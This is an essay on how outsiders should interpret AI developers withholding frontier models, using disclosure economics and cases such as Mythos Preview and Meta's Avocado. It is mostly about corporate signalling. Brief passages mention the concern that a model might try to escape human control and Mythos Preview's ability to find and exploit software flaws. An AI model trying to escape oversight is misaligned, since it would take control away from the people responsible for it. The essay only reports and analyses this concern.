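# When withholding a frontier AI model signals danger rather than weakness

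## What AI developers withhold, and from whom

In March 2026 Meta postponed an AI model code-named Avocado, and the press read the delay as a failure. When Anthropic announced in April that it would not release Claude Mythos Preview, the press took the decision as a sign of danger.

Few people outside either company had used its model, so both readings were largely inferences from what the companies and their insiders revealed. Avocado and Mythos Preview were attempts at a frontier model, meaning a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability anyone has reached at the time. According to AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025), such a model normally spends months inside the company before release while staff test it, refine it and often use it. Sometimes the company never releases it. A withheld model is a trained model that its developer does not make generally available,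 even if its own staff or a few partners use it. Everyone else has to guess why it was withheld, and economists have long studied a similar problem, in which a seller knows a product's quality, the buyer does not, and the seller chooses how much to tell.

Sources told Mills (2026) that by November 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. The article, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, drew on more than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates, some of which concerned whether to stop releasing frontier models to the public altogether.

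### What a developer can hold back

A developer can keep a model's existence secret, refuse access to it, keep its test results private, or decline to say why it is holding the model back. These choices are largely independent.

Secrecy is most complete when a developer hides that a model exists, and outsiders mostly learn of such secrecy when it fails. ITPro reported that a data leak set off speculation about Mythos before Anthropic announced the model. In July 2025, a US government employee accidentally leaked access to at least 52 of the internal language models at Elon Musk's xAI, according to AI Frontiers. Developers can also disclose a model only in part. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), a redacted document from August, labels one of the models it analyzes "Model 2".

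A company can also announce a model and refuse access to it. In 2025 OpenAI announced a model with gold-medal-level performance at the world's most prestigious mathematics competition and said it would not release the model for months. Outsiders may still learn much about such a model from what it produces. A mathematician at Anthropic presented a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which had been unproven for more than 150 years, and Mills notes that the work relied on a research version of Claude that the company had not released.

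A developer can describe a model at length and still leave out the test result that readers most want. Anthropic publicized thousands of software flaws that Mythos Preview had found, but did not publish how often the model flagged sound code as faulty. Schneier on Security's *Mythos Sets the World on Edge* identified this gap as the main obstacle to judging whether the showcased successes were typical. *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Ball, 2026) quotes Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, conceding about the company's safety documents that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit".

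Anthropic itself gave a reason for withholding Mythos Preview, while the explanation for Avocado's delay came from unnamed people who spoke to reporters.

### Degrees of access

Release is a matter of degree, and the most restricted option is internal use only, usually called *internal deployment*. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) separates two cases: a company may use a model internally first and release it later, or use it only internally for the model's whole life. Mythos Preview went into internal use on February 24, 2026, six weeks before the public announcement. Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, instead define an internally deployed model as one that does privileged tasks inside the developer, such as AI research, generating training data or maintaining core infrastructure, even if the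 public can use the same model. As their definition suggests, withheld models are rarely idle and may be helping to build the next model.

The next option is to give access only to selected partners. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes a program that offered Mythos Preview to eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organizations that maintain important software. The terms allowed only defensive security work. Anthropic added about 150 organizations in June (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026), and since October security teams have been able to apply for one of three tiers of access. Many people in a group of that size can contradict the developer, but only if their contracts allow them to talk.

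A developer can also release a model with safeguards that block or weaken its performance in risky areas. Claude Fable 5.2, which anyone can use, and Claude Mythos 5.2, which only vetted organizations can use, are the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. On a test of scientific research tasks, Fable scores 74.6% and Mythos 75.3%, a gap Anthropic attributes to tasks where the safeguards intervene. General release, the most open option, means any customer can use the model, usually still with some safeguards.

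This scale does not cover the case where a company trains a very large model, keeps it, and sells smaller models that it has trained to imitate the large one (a technique called distillation). Customers may use the smaller models without ever having heard of the large one.

### The audiences

Customers want to know how good the model will be and when they can have it, since they may be deciding whether to wait or to sign with a competitor. Investors care about future revenue, and a delay can mean either a missed product or a valuable one. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that Anthropic's shares rose roughly 7% when it announced on November 30, 2026 that it had pushed back training of its next model by at least six weeks for safety and security work. One morning of trading is weak evidence, however, and investors may have been reacting to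 rumors, which had spread over the same weekend, that Anthropic had made a breakthrough against encryption.

Rivals want to know how far ahead the developer is and which methods are working. Charnock and colleagues point out that even dry facts, such as the share of computing power a company devotes to internal models, could expose its research strategy. They also warn that news of a large shift toward internal use could push competitors to speed up their own shift.

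Governments want to know whether a model threatens security and whether they should step in. Some now have legal powers to ask, though *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) finds that these powers do not fully cover internal use. The public has the least information and a broad interest in whether the company is building something that could hurt people who never bought it. Employees who spoke to Mills said they feared that executives would choose profits over safety, which is roughly what skeptical members of the public suspect when they read any corporate statement.

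A public statement reaches all of these groups at once, but the developer often wants to tell them different things. It may want to tell investors that the model is strong and regulators that it is under control. Private channels partly solve this problem. Charnock and colleagues recommend giving the public high-level summaries and sharing the sensitive details with regulators and trusted third parties under confidentiality agreements.

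### Reasons for holding a model back

At least six reasons recur in developers' statements, press reports and research on the subject:

- The model disappoints. Avocado performed somewhere between Google's Gemini 2.5 and its successor Gemini 3, a source told Rajan, Nair and Paul (2026), in *Meta pushes AI model 'Avocado' rollout to May or later, NYT reports*. Quartz summed up the press accounts as a model that trailed its leading rivals in reasoning, coding and writing.
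- The model is hazardous. Anthropic's stated ground for withholding Mythos Preview was largely its skill at finding and exploiting unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers.
- It costs too much to serve. Every answer uses computing power, and a very large model may cost more to run than customers will pay.
- The developer wants to keep it from rivals. Competitors could use the model to speed up their own research, or distill its answers into a copy. In interviews for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), half of the 20 researchers who gave a clear answer expected companies to keep models capable of AI research internal. Only 20% expected public release.
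- Safety work is unfinished. OpenAI reported spending six months on safety research, risk assessment and revision before it released GPT-4 in 2023. Amodei said that Anthropic's six-week delay of November 2026 could grow if the company was unhappy with its progress by January, according to Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*. (That delay applied to training, so there was no finished model to withhold yet.)
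- A government asks for it, or orders it. Anthropic made Claude Mythos 5 unavailable in 2026 because of US export controls, then restored access for a set of American organizations once the government approved.

The first reason implies a weak model, while hazard and secrecy imply one that is strong in at least some respect. Cost is ambiguous, because an expensive model may be excellent or only slightly better than a cheap one. Unfinished safety work is also ambiguous. It suggests that the model can do something worrying, but a company with a mediocre model could give the same explanation for a late launch.

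A developer can also have several reasons at once and choose which to mention. With Mythos Preview, Anthropic wrote in April that it first needed safeguards that could detect and block the most dangerous outputs, so hazard and unfinished safety work were one reason. Cost may also have played a part. Anthropic set a price of $25 per million input tokens (the word fragments by which developers bill) for partners who used up their free credits, whereas Mythos 5.2 now starts at $8. But prices are a poor guide to costs, and Anthropic did not give cost as a reason.

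### Evaluations, system cards and capability thresholds

Developers run capability evaluations to learn what a model can do, including what harm it could help cause. Many are automated and score the model on a fixed set of tasks. In others, experts probe the model for dangerous knowledge, or uplift trials compare how well participants do a task with and without the model's help. Simulations of a real threat are harder to design. They need realistic conditions, safe procedures and enough statistical power to detect a meaningful effect, according to the Frontier Model Forum's industry guidance, *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025). Developers run some of these tests on a "helpful-only" version of the model, which has no safeguards, to find out what the model could do if its safeguards failed.

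The results go into a system card, which some developers call a model card and which describes a model's capabilities, tests and safeguards. *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims* traces the form to a proposal by Mitchell and colleagues for a short document to accompany a trained model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview has more than 240 pages. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) observe in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* that most frontier developers now document their safety tests publicly in this way. Developers still decide for themselves how much of the method to include.

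Developers usually publish a system card when they release a model. The Mythos Preview card was the first that Anthropic had published for a model without general commercial release. When developers withhold a model, then, they usually keep its test results private too, so outsiders can't see the evidence that would explain the decision.

Some results matter more than others because they bear on a capability threshold, a level of ability set in advance at which a developer's own safety framework calls for stronger safeguards or further review. Anthropic's framework is the Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's is the Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind's is the Frontier Safety Framework. One of Anthropic's thresholds concerned AI that speeds up AI research enough to compress two years of progress into one. Anthropic concluded that Mythos Preview fell short of this threshold, but with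 less confidence than for any earlier model.

A withheld model has not necessarily crossed such a threshold. In a footnote to the Mythos Preview system card, Anthropic states that its decision to withhold the model did not stem from the requirements of its Responsible Scaling Policy. Crossing a threshold also does not guarantee that a company will stop. In the LessWrong discussion *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy*, a critic of an earlier version of the policy argued that it did not strictly require a pause and that Anthropic was unlikely to pause until its safeguards were sufficient. Companies can also change their thresholds. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report has sections on updated thresholds for automated AI research and for novel biological and chemical weapons.

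### Verifiable disclosure and cheap talk

How much an outsider should learn from a developer's statement depends on whether anyone can check it. Economists call a statement a verifiable disclosure if the audience can establish its truth, so the sender can stay silent but cannot lie. Anthropic made one when it reported that Mythos Preview had found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security. The maintainers have since patched the flaw, and programmers can inspect the fix. For flaws still awaiting a patch, Anthropic published cryptographic hashes, which are short strings computed from a text so that nobody can feasibly find a different text with the same string. Once the company reveals the details, anyone can recompute the hash and confirm that the text has not changed since April. Until then, the hash does not show whether the flaw is real. The OpenBSD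 patch shows that there was a flaw, but not how much human help the model had in finding it.

Cheap talk is a statement that costs nothing to make and that the audience cannot check. After the reports about Avocado, a Meta spokesperson told Rajan and colleagues that "our next model will be good". A company with an excellent model would have said this, and so would a company with a poor one, so on the day it told readers almost nothing. (Few real statements are cheap talk in the purest sense. Meta would eventually release something, and a habit of empty promises has a price.)

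Ordinary readers can only partly check most of what developers publish about withheld models. A benchmark score in a system card is precise, and lying about it would be risky because partners and government testers also use the model, but an ordinary reader cannot rerun the test. Safety claims are even harder to check. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that companies do not make structured claims about risk that anyone could clearly verify or falsify, and that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control.

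One remedy is to let outside evaluators see what developers withhold from the public. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposed that every frontier company give a team of outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have, and called this the key step for making commitments about the pace of development verifiable. In October 2026 Anthropic began giving such access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models. *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) explained that the company could not publish everything itself because some information would help malicious actors and some was commercially sensitive. METR will publish the results of its own risk assessments, so readers who cannot see the underlying evidence will at least have the judgment of evaluators who have seen it and do not work for the developer.

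## Why silence is read as bad news

When no outside evaluator has seen a withheld model, outsiders have to interpret the developer's silence. Between 1978 and 1981, a few economists developed the unraveling argument, which explains why a buyer should assume the worst when a seller stays silent.

In George Akerlof's 1970 account of the market for "lemons", or bad used cars, buyers who cannot tell good cars from bad will pay only an average price, so the owners of good cars keep them. Partly in reply, Viscusi (1978), in *A Note on "Lemons" Markets with Quality Certification*, asked what happens if sellers with above-average quality can get it certified instead of leaving the market. Using examples from the labor market, he found that certification "unravels from the top down". The best certify first, which lowers the average of those who remain and gives the next best a reason to follow.

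*Disclosure Laws and Take-Over Bids* (Grossman and Hart, 1980) applied the idea to corporate takeovers. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) then generalized it to a single seller facing many buyers, and *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) proved much the same result for a salesman who chooses which facts to report.

### From 50 down to zero

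Suppose a product's quality is a number between 0 and 100, with every value equally likely. Only the seller knows the number. The seller can prove it for free or stay silent, but cannot lie. Buyers pay whatever they expect the quality to be.

If every seller stayed silent, buyers would pay 50, the average. But a seller with a quality of 80 would lose 30 by staying silent, so that seller discloses, and so does everyone else above 50. Buyers now know that a silent seller's quality is between 0 and 50, so they pay 25. That price is too low for anyone between 25 and 50, so those sellers disclose as well.

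| Range of silent sellers | What silence is worth | Who now prefers to disclose |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 100 | 50 | above 50 |
| 0 to 50 | 25 | 25 to 50 |
| 0 to 25 | 12.5 | 12.5 to 25 |
| 0 to 12.5 | 6.25 | 6.25 to 12.5 |

The amount a buyer would offer a silent seller halves at each step, and by the tenth it is less than 0.1. People work through these steps in their heads, so a buyer who follows the reasoning can offer a silent seller nothing from the start.

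There is also a shorter proof. If the process stopped at some cutoff T above zero, with everyone below T silent, silence would be worth T/2. A seller just below T could get nearly T by disclosing, so the cutoff could not hold. The only possible cutoff is therefore zero. Smith's *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8* proves this for any continuous spread of quality, using the fact that the average of the values below a cutoff is always lower than the cutoff.

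Smith's example uses students whose grade averages are spread evenly from 2.0 to 4.0. If only those above 3.8 disclose, the audience will expect a silent student to have a 2.9. Students above 2.9 then have reason to disclose too, which lowers the expectation to 2.45, and this repeats until it reaches 2.0. Silence therefore leads the audience to assume the lowest value it thinks possible, which may not be very low. If everyone is sure that a leading AI company's next model will at least match its last one, the worst they can infer from silence is that the new model is no better than the last.

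The argument also covers vague statements. Grossman imagines a box containing up to 100 apples. A seller who says it holds at least six must have exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said "at least seven" and charged more. By the same logic, if an AI developer says only that its new model beats its old one, the audience should assume the improvement is small.

Milgrom calls the buyer's attitude "extreme skepticism". He also works out a case in which the salesman has many facts and the buyer has time for only a few. The salesman then reports the most favorable ones, and the buyer infers that each of the others is no better than the weakest one reported. (This version assumes that the facts are comparable, which benchmark scores often are not.)

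This argument applies even without competition. Grossman thought it fairly obvious that sellers with rivals would disclose to stand out, and called it "remarkable" that a monopolist would also disclose. He was especially interested in new products, which buyers know little about and often only one seller offers at first. A new frontier model fits that description fairly well.

### What the argument assumes

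Unraveling doesn't always work, since sellers in many markets keep quiet. If it did, a law against lying would be enough and nobody would need a law requiring disclosure. In their research review *Quality Disclosure and Certification*, Dranove and Jin (2010) find this silence unsurprising because the basic result needs eight assumptions, many of them strong. Several of these assumptions are doubtful for AI developers.

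Silence is read as bad news only if the audience knows that the sender has the information. Asseyer and Weksler, in *Certification Design with Common Values*, single out the assumption that every seller knows the quality of its own goods. Milgrom goes further and assumes that buyers can check even the statement "I have reported everything I know". For general ability, the audience's knowledge can mostly be assumed once outsiders know that a model exists, because any serious developer will have run the standard benchmarks. The condition is weaker for dangerous abilities, since a developer may not have run the right test, and it fails completely for a model that nobody outside has heard of.

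The argument also assumes that disclosure has no downside for the developer. Publishing a benchmark score costs almost no money, but competitors may learn something useful from it, and even a small downside gives some developers with decent models a reason to stay quiet.

The claim must also be verifiable. Grossman contrasts the weight of a diamond, which anyone can check, with a doctor's claim to be the best ulcer doctor in the world. A released model is closer to the diamond, because thousands of customers can test it. Only the few partners and evaluators with access can verify claims about a withheld model.

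The argument that silence signals weakness also requires everyone to agree on what makes a model better. People mostly agree about reasoning, coding and writing. But the ability to break into computer systems attracts a security team and alarms a government, so this condition fails for the models that people worry about most. If an audience cares only about harm, developers with the safest models disclose first, and the audience takes silence as a sign of danger.

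Even that reversed version can stall when the whole industry has something to hide. Dranove and Jin give the example of cigarettes. A company with a less harmful brand may have reason not to publish its figures, even though they compare well with its rivals', because they would teach smokers how harmful cigarettes are in general and cut demand for all of them. An AI company could have the same worry about publishing detailed evidence that its model was less dangerous than its rivals'.

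The audience also has to follow every step of the reasoning. Dranove and Jin note that consumers may not know a rating exists, may not understand it, or may draw naive conclusions when a seller leaves it out. Professional investors in AI companies have the money and motive to think about what a company has not told them. Most chatbot users have probably never heard of the model that the developer withheld, and experiments give reason to doubt that even attentive people complete the reasoning.

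Finally, there is only one audience in the simple story, but an AI developer almost always has more than one. A score that pleases investors may prompt a call from a regulator, and a company that stays quiet for that reason will look weak to investors who don't know why.

Silence is more likely to be read as bad news when a company is known to have tested a model, nearly everyone wants the ability in question, and the audience is investors. Meta's two delayed models come close to meeting these conditions.

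### Behemoth, Avocado and the missed date

In April 2025 Meta released some smaller Llama models but withheld the flagship, Behemoth. Its launch slipped to June and then to "fall or later". *Why Meta reportedly delayed its Behemoth AI model rollout* (Nusca, 2025) summarized a Wall Street Journal report that engineers were struggling to improve the model substantially. Senior executives blamed the team behind Llama 4, and the delays raised concerns inside Meta about its AI spending, which made up most of a planned $72 billion in capital expenditure that year. Meta did not comment.

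Meta released the smaller models in this family, so a general policy of secrecy could not explain why it held back the largest. High running costs could still explain it, and outsiders could not have known from the delay alone which explanation was right.

According to Nusca, Meta had never publicly committed to a date for Behemoth. That weakens the inference. Developers are always working on models they have not released, so outsiders can usually infer very little from the absence of a launch. They can infer more when they expected a launch by a certain day.

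A missed launch date can be much stronger evidence of a weak model than ordinary silence, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose observers think a model is equally likely to be strong or weak, and that strong models meet their launch dates 90% of the time and weak ones 40% of the time. If the date passes with no launch, the probability that the model is strong drops from 50% to about 14%. Now suppose there is no launch date, and that in any given month developers stay quiet about strong models 90% of the time and about weak ones 95% of the time. A quiet month then lowers the probability only to about 49%.

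The expected release date can come from the press rather than the company, as it did with Avocado. Media outlets had reported in December 2025 that Meta planned to launch the model in the first quarter of 2026, according to *Meta delays rollout of new AI model code-named ‘Avocado’*. On March 12 the New York Times reported that Meta had pushed the launch from that month to at least May. A date from unnamed sources is weaker evidence than a promise from the company, since the sources may be wrong or the plan may have been tentative. Investors could still measure the delay against it.

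By then Meta had more at stake in its next model. According to The Decoder's *Meta delays its next AI model Avocado*, the company had lost momentum with Llama 4. Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, had since spent billions on a recovery, including $14.3 billion invested in the data company Scale AI. Scale AI's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, came to run Meta's frontier AI division. Rajan and colleagues put Meta's planned capital spending for 2026 at between $115 billion and $135 billion, well above the 2025 figure.

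The Times also explained the delay. In Meta's internal tests, Avocado performed better than Google's Gemini 2.5 but worse than Gemini 3.0. It beat Meta's previous model but also trailed the best models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Meta's leaders had discussed temporarily licensing Gemini from Google but had not decided whether to do so. Meta was already planning a next-generation model, code-named Watermelon.

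Avocado was mediocre by frontier standards but probably better than the worst that outsiders would have thought possible. An investor who applied the unraveling argument strictly and assumed that Avocado was no better than its predecessor would have been too pessimistic. A strong release later in the year would not have proved the leaked results wrong, because Meta was using the delay to keep working on the model.

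### What the fall in Meta's shares shows

Meta's shares fell on March 13, the first trading day after the report. Published figures range from 2% to 4.5%, and much of the difference is due to the time of day. Martin (2026), in *Meta Stock on Sidelines Amid Reported AI Delays*, reported them down 2% at $625 in mid-morning. Suresh (2026), in *META Shares Slip Most In 4 Months After Reported AI Model Delay*, reported that by the afternoon the loss had passed 4% and was the largest since October 30. Lapshin (2026) gave 4.5%, which matches the day's low of $609.55.

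MarketBeat's *Meta Platforms (NASDAQ:META) Stock Price Down 3.8%* probably has the most useful figure, a last trade of $613.71 against the previous close of $638.18. MarketBeat describes this as mid-day trading, but more shares had already changed hands than in an average full session, so the price likely comes from late in the day. The 3.8% drop is roughly $60 billion for a company worth about $1.55 trillion after the fall. TradingKey's *Meta Platforms Inc Stock (META) Moved Down by 3.29% on Mar 13* reports a somewhat smaller drop and a 0.47% decline for the software and IT services sector, so most of the move was specific to Meta.

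The fall in Meta's share price is not clear evidence of unraveling, because investors were reacting to more than Meta's failure to show its model on time. The report of the delay also included the poor test results and the talk of licensing a competitor's model, and any of the three could have moved the price by itself. Behemoth is no clearer a case, because the Journal reported the delay and the engineers' difficulties together. A clean test would need a company that missed a release date without anyone outside knowing why.

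The fall in Meta's shares counts slightly against the strict theory. If investors had already taken Meta's silence about Avocado to mean the worst possible model, news that it beat Gemini 2.5 should have pleased them. The fall suggests that they had expected something better, which is reasonable if they thought the model was not due yet. This fits the idea that silence carries little information before a deadline.

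Meta's share price is also an imprecise measure of what people thought about one model, because the company earns its money mainly from advertising. Its revenue in the previous quarter had grown 24%. Some users of Stocktwits, a social network for investors, dismissed the delay, saying it would not affect earnings, and sentiment about Meta on the site went from bearish to bullish over the same 24 hours. TradingKey also names regulatory pressure as a cause of the fall.

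The unraveling argument applies better to what Meta did after the report appeared. By then everyone knew that the company had test results, and investors agreed on what a good result would look like. If the Times was wrong, Meta could have published a few scores. Instead, according to Lapshin, its spokesman Dave Arnold said that the model would be good and, more importantly, would show how fast Meta was improving. One would expect a company to emphasize its rate of improvement if its current results were unimpressive. Meta may have had innocent reasons for withholding the scores, since those of an unfinished model go out of date quickly and competitors would have read them too. But it would have had a strong reason to publish that week if its results beat Gemini 3.0, so its silence made the leaked account more believable.

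## Why silence can stay ambiguous

Unraveling assumes that disclosure is free and that the audience knows the seller has something to disclose. In the 1980s economists worked out how much sellers can hide by staying silent when either assumption fails. Later work added that good companies may also keep quiet to avoid a price war.

### When disclosure has a cost

Jovanovic (1982) and Verrecchia (1983) each added a fixed cost of disclosure to the basic argument. The cost can be the expense of producing and checking the evidence. In Verrecchia's version, it is the harm to the company when competitors, employees or others use the information against it. *Discretionary Disclosure* (Zhu, 2015) sets out this version step by step.

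If disclosure costs 10 in the earlier example, where a seller's quality is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100, sellers above some threshold t disclose and the rest stay silent. The silent sellers have an average quality of t/2, so buyers pay them t/2. A seller at the threshold must do equally well either way, so t − 10 = t/2. The threshold is therefore 20, and silent sellers receive 10.

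A seller with a quality of 15 now does better by staying silent and getting 10, since proving its quality would leave only 5 after the cost. A seller with a quality of 2 also stays silent and gets 10, so buyers can't tell the two apart. More generally, Zhu writes that the information may be bad, or it may be good but not good enough to justify the cost.

When quality is spread evenly from zero, the threshold for disclosure is twice the cost. At a cost of 50, the threshold reaches 100, the best possible quality, and nobody discloses. Smith gives the general rule that disclosure stops completely once the cost reaches the gap between the best possible quality and the average. How good an undisclosed model could be therefore depends on how much the developer would lose by disclosing. Only a weak model is worth hiding if a benchmark score would tell competitors very little, but a developer might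 hide a good one if the evidence would reveal a valuable training method.

Zhu notes that a secret may become less valuable with time, which reduces the cost of disclosing it and lowers the threshold, so a company may eventually publish what it first withheld. She also suggests that a manager may report late in the hope that good news will turn up to offset the bad. Either explanation could apply to an AI developer that publishes scores months late. The second seems to fit Meta better, since it kept working on Avocado during the delay.

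Sellers as a group would be better off if none disclosed. In the example, the 80% who disclose have an average quality of 60 and keep 50 of it, while the silent 20% get 10. The average seller ends up with 42, compared with 50 if everyone had stayed silent. Smith concludes that a company would like to commit in advance never to disclose. The commitment would be hard to keep, because a company that turned out to have an excellent product would want to break it.

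The weakest assumption here is probably that the cost of disclosure is fixed, because a competitor can usually learn more from a breakthrough than from a mediocre result. Smith describes a 1990 model by Wagenhofer in which good news makes some other party more likely to act against the company. In some of its equilibria (outcomes in which nobody gains by changing strategy), the company discloses only moderate news and stays silent about both the best and the worst. For an AI developer, the other party could be a competitor or a regulator.

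### When there may be nothing to disclose

Managers also withhold information that competitors can't use. *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (Dye, 1985) considers, for example, forecasts of annual earnings, which would move a company's share price without changing its later earnings. Its best-known explanation is that investors aren't sure the manager has the information, and a manager who doesn't have it can't prove that. Jung and Kwon developed the model further in 1988.

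Let q be the probability that the seller has a result it can prove, and suppose that proving it is free. The silent sellers now come in two groups:

- Sellers with no result. They are a share 1 − q of all sellers, and their average quality is 50.
- Sellers with a result below the threshold t. They are a share q × t/100, and their average quality is t/2.

Buyers pay the average over both groups:

S = [(1 − q) × 50 + q × (t/100) × (t/2)] / [(1 − q) + q × t/100]

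Since disclosure is free, a seller at the threshold is indifferent when t = S. Solving that for the even spread gives

t = 100 × √(1 − q) / (1 + √(1 − q))

| Chance that the seller has a result | Threshold, and what silence is worth | Chance that a silent seller is hiding a result |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 41.4 | 29% |
| 75% | 33.3 | 50% |
| 90% | 24.0 | 68% |
| 99% | 9.1 | 90% |

As the chance approaches 100%, the value of silence goes to zero and the full unraveling returns. The better known it is that a developer has a finished, tested model, the worse its silence looks. Raising the chance from 90% to 99% lowers the value of silence by about 15 points, nearly as much as raising it from 50% to 90%.

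Sellers with bad results benefit from the doubt. In the top row, a seller with a quality of 5 gets 41. Sellers with no result lose, since they also get 41 but are worth 50 on average. A developer with a weak model therefore has a motive to hide the model's existence as well as its scores.

The last column shows that silence is evidence that the seller has no result. Buyers who initially put the chance that the seller has a result at 50% lower it to 29% when they hear nothing, because a seller with a good result would probably have shown it.

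The threshold is also the lowest average quality that outsiders should expect behind a developer's silence. Smith cites a 2011 result by Acharya, DeMarzo and Kremer that no other policy for choosing what to disclose could make that average lower. Outsiders who think there is an even chance that the developer has a result should therefore expect an average of at least 41, even if they have no idea how it decides what to publish.

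Smith points out that the economic model works equally well if some sellers know their quality but can't prove it, or don't care what buyers think. So a developer that has run a test "has a result" here only if it can prove the result and cares what outsiders think. Both exceptions are plausible in AI, because outsiders can't check much of the evidence about a withheld model, and a developer with plenty of money and no launch planned may not mind being underrated for a few months. So q can stay well below 100% even when everyone knows that the AI model exists.

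A good reputation leads outsiders to value a silent developer more highly, but it doesn't make the developer more likely to disclose. If everyone expects its next model to fall between 50 and 150 instead of between 0 and 100, the disclosure threshold at even odds rises from 41 to 91, and the developer discloses as often as before. Smith makes the same point about profitable companies, whose higher profits investors already expect.

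Smith suggests using the cost explanation when managers clearly have the information, and Dye's explanation when results arrive at times that outsiders can't predict. An AI developer can move from one case to the other. Before outsiders know that it has trained and tested a model, its silence may mean that it has nothing to report. Once they know, cost is the main innocent explanation left. When they think it probably has a result but aren't sure, both explanations apply. For example, with a 90% chance of a result and a disclosure cost of 10, the developer discloses only results above about 35, and outsiders value its silence at about 25.

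### When proof would start a price war

In both of these models, a seller with an excellent product would prove its quality if disclosure were free. Hotz and Xiao (2006), in *Strategic Information Disclosure*, found a case in which such a seller would stay silent. They were partly trying to explain why associations of used-car dealers, restaurants and hospitals had fought disclosure rules that their better members should have welcomed.

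One economic model has two firms at opposite ends of a street, each selling a product of high or low quality. Customers prefer the nearer firm, and distance can stand for any difference in taste. Some customers care a lot about quality, while others only want something adequate. Each firm knows the other's quality and can prove its own for free. The firms first decide whether to disclose and then set their prices.

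Suppose firms A and B both sell high-quality products, but only B has proved it, and the customers who care most about quality live near B. If A proves its quality too, customers see two equally good products and the firms have to compete on price. If A stays silent, B appeals to the customers who care most about quality and A to the rest, and both can charge more.

An example calculated from the paper's equations shows how much A can gain by staying silent. In this example, the share of quality lovers rises steadily from zero at A's end of the street to 100% at B's. Travelling the whole street costs a customer 10, and a quality lover values high quality at 8 more than low quality. If A discloses, it charges 10 and sells to half the customers, for a profit of 5 per customer in the market. If it stays silent, it sells to only 47% of them but charges about 11.8, for a profit of 5.6.

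A would also stay silent if its quality were low. Customers therefore learn nothing from its silence and go on expecting average quality.

Hotz and Xiao acknowledge that this outcome fails if customers assume an unproven product is bad, because A then has to disclose and the unraveling returns. The result also requires a rival of known high quality and customers who are sorted by taste. Some AI markets might look like this, with one developer serving people who want a decent assistant and another serving engineers who pay for the best. But the argument is about products on sale, so it would better explain why a released model's scores are missing than why a developer withholds a model.

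### Models that outsiders learn of late

Dye's explanation fits internal models best, because outsiders often don't know whether one exists. On September 8, 2026, OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, by showing that the standard equations for fluid motion can break down. According to Yicai's *OpenAI内部模型88小时暴力攻克千禧年数学难题* (2026), this was the first time OpenAI had revealed the model. It solved up to 48% of a selection of open mathematical problems, about three times the best result of GPT-6 Astra, the company's public model. Before the announcement, most outsiders could only have suspected that OpenAI had a better model than Astra.

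OpenAI had not hidden the model for long, because training began only in late August, according to The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026). The company also didn't know what the model could do. On September 1, after hearing rumors that two Millennium problems had fallen, it set the model to work on all six that remained. "We didn't expect it to solve any," said Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher. The effort took 88 hours, up to 10,000 copies of the model working at once, and millions of dollars in computing. Until it ended, OpenAI was uninformed in Dye's sense. A silent developer may have a very strong model but no striking result to hide, because it has not yet paid to find the model's limits.

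Leaks mainly affect the audience's estimate of the probability that a model exists. If a leak raises that estimate from 50% to 90%, the value of silence falls from 41 to 24, even if the leak reveals nothing about the model's quality. Developers with models between those two values would now rather disclose, so leaks should prompt announcements from companies with respectable models. Anthropic's announcement of Mythos Preview after a data leak fits this pattern, although the company may have planned to announce it anyway. The leak of access to xAI's 52 internal models was less informative than it seems, since many of them may have been variants or abandoned experiments.

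A leak can also be wrong. The rumors that reached OpenAI seem to have come at least partly from the work of Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic. As Willison (2026), in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, tells it, the pair had a breakthrough on August 15 after almost a year, and then learned that OpenAI had heard of Anthropic resolving "a major open problem". But they had used OpenAI's own coding tool, Codex, as well as Claude, and the work for which OpenAI later recognized their priority was on a related problem, the Euler equations. The rumor apparently exaggerated the result, and it was poor evidence that Anthropic had a hidden model. OpenAI still acted on it. (Buckmaster has questioned whether OpenAI's models learned from the pair's Codex sessions. OpenAI replied that its researchers and agents did not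 see the work before publication, but that it could not rule out that de-identified data from the sessions had helped improve its models.)

A published proof gives outsiders evidence that an AI model exists and of how good it is. OpenAI and Anthropic have both released proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step, so a mathematician can confirm the result without access to the model. In mathematics, at least, this removes one obstacle in Dye's model, a seller's inability to prove what it knows. A developer has no comparable way to prove that its model is safe or that it doesn't have a better one.

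A proof shows the least that a model can do, and that minimum can soon be out of date. *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (Anthropic, August 10, 2026) reported that an unreleased research version of Claude had failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the zeros of a particular function. Claude did raise the minimum share of zeros proven to behave as the hypothesis predicts from 41.6% to 67.2%, but Anthropic did not expect the same techniques to lead to a full proof. *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He's Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reported that by November 20 Alpöge had announced a proof, which he said he had discovered with Claude, and shared millions of lines of Lean code. Anyone who judged Anthropic's unreleased capabilities by the August result was badly underestimating them three months later, whether or not the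 same version of Claude produced both results.

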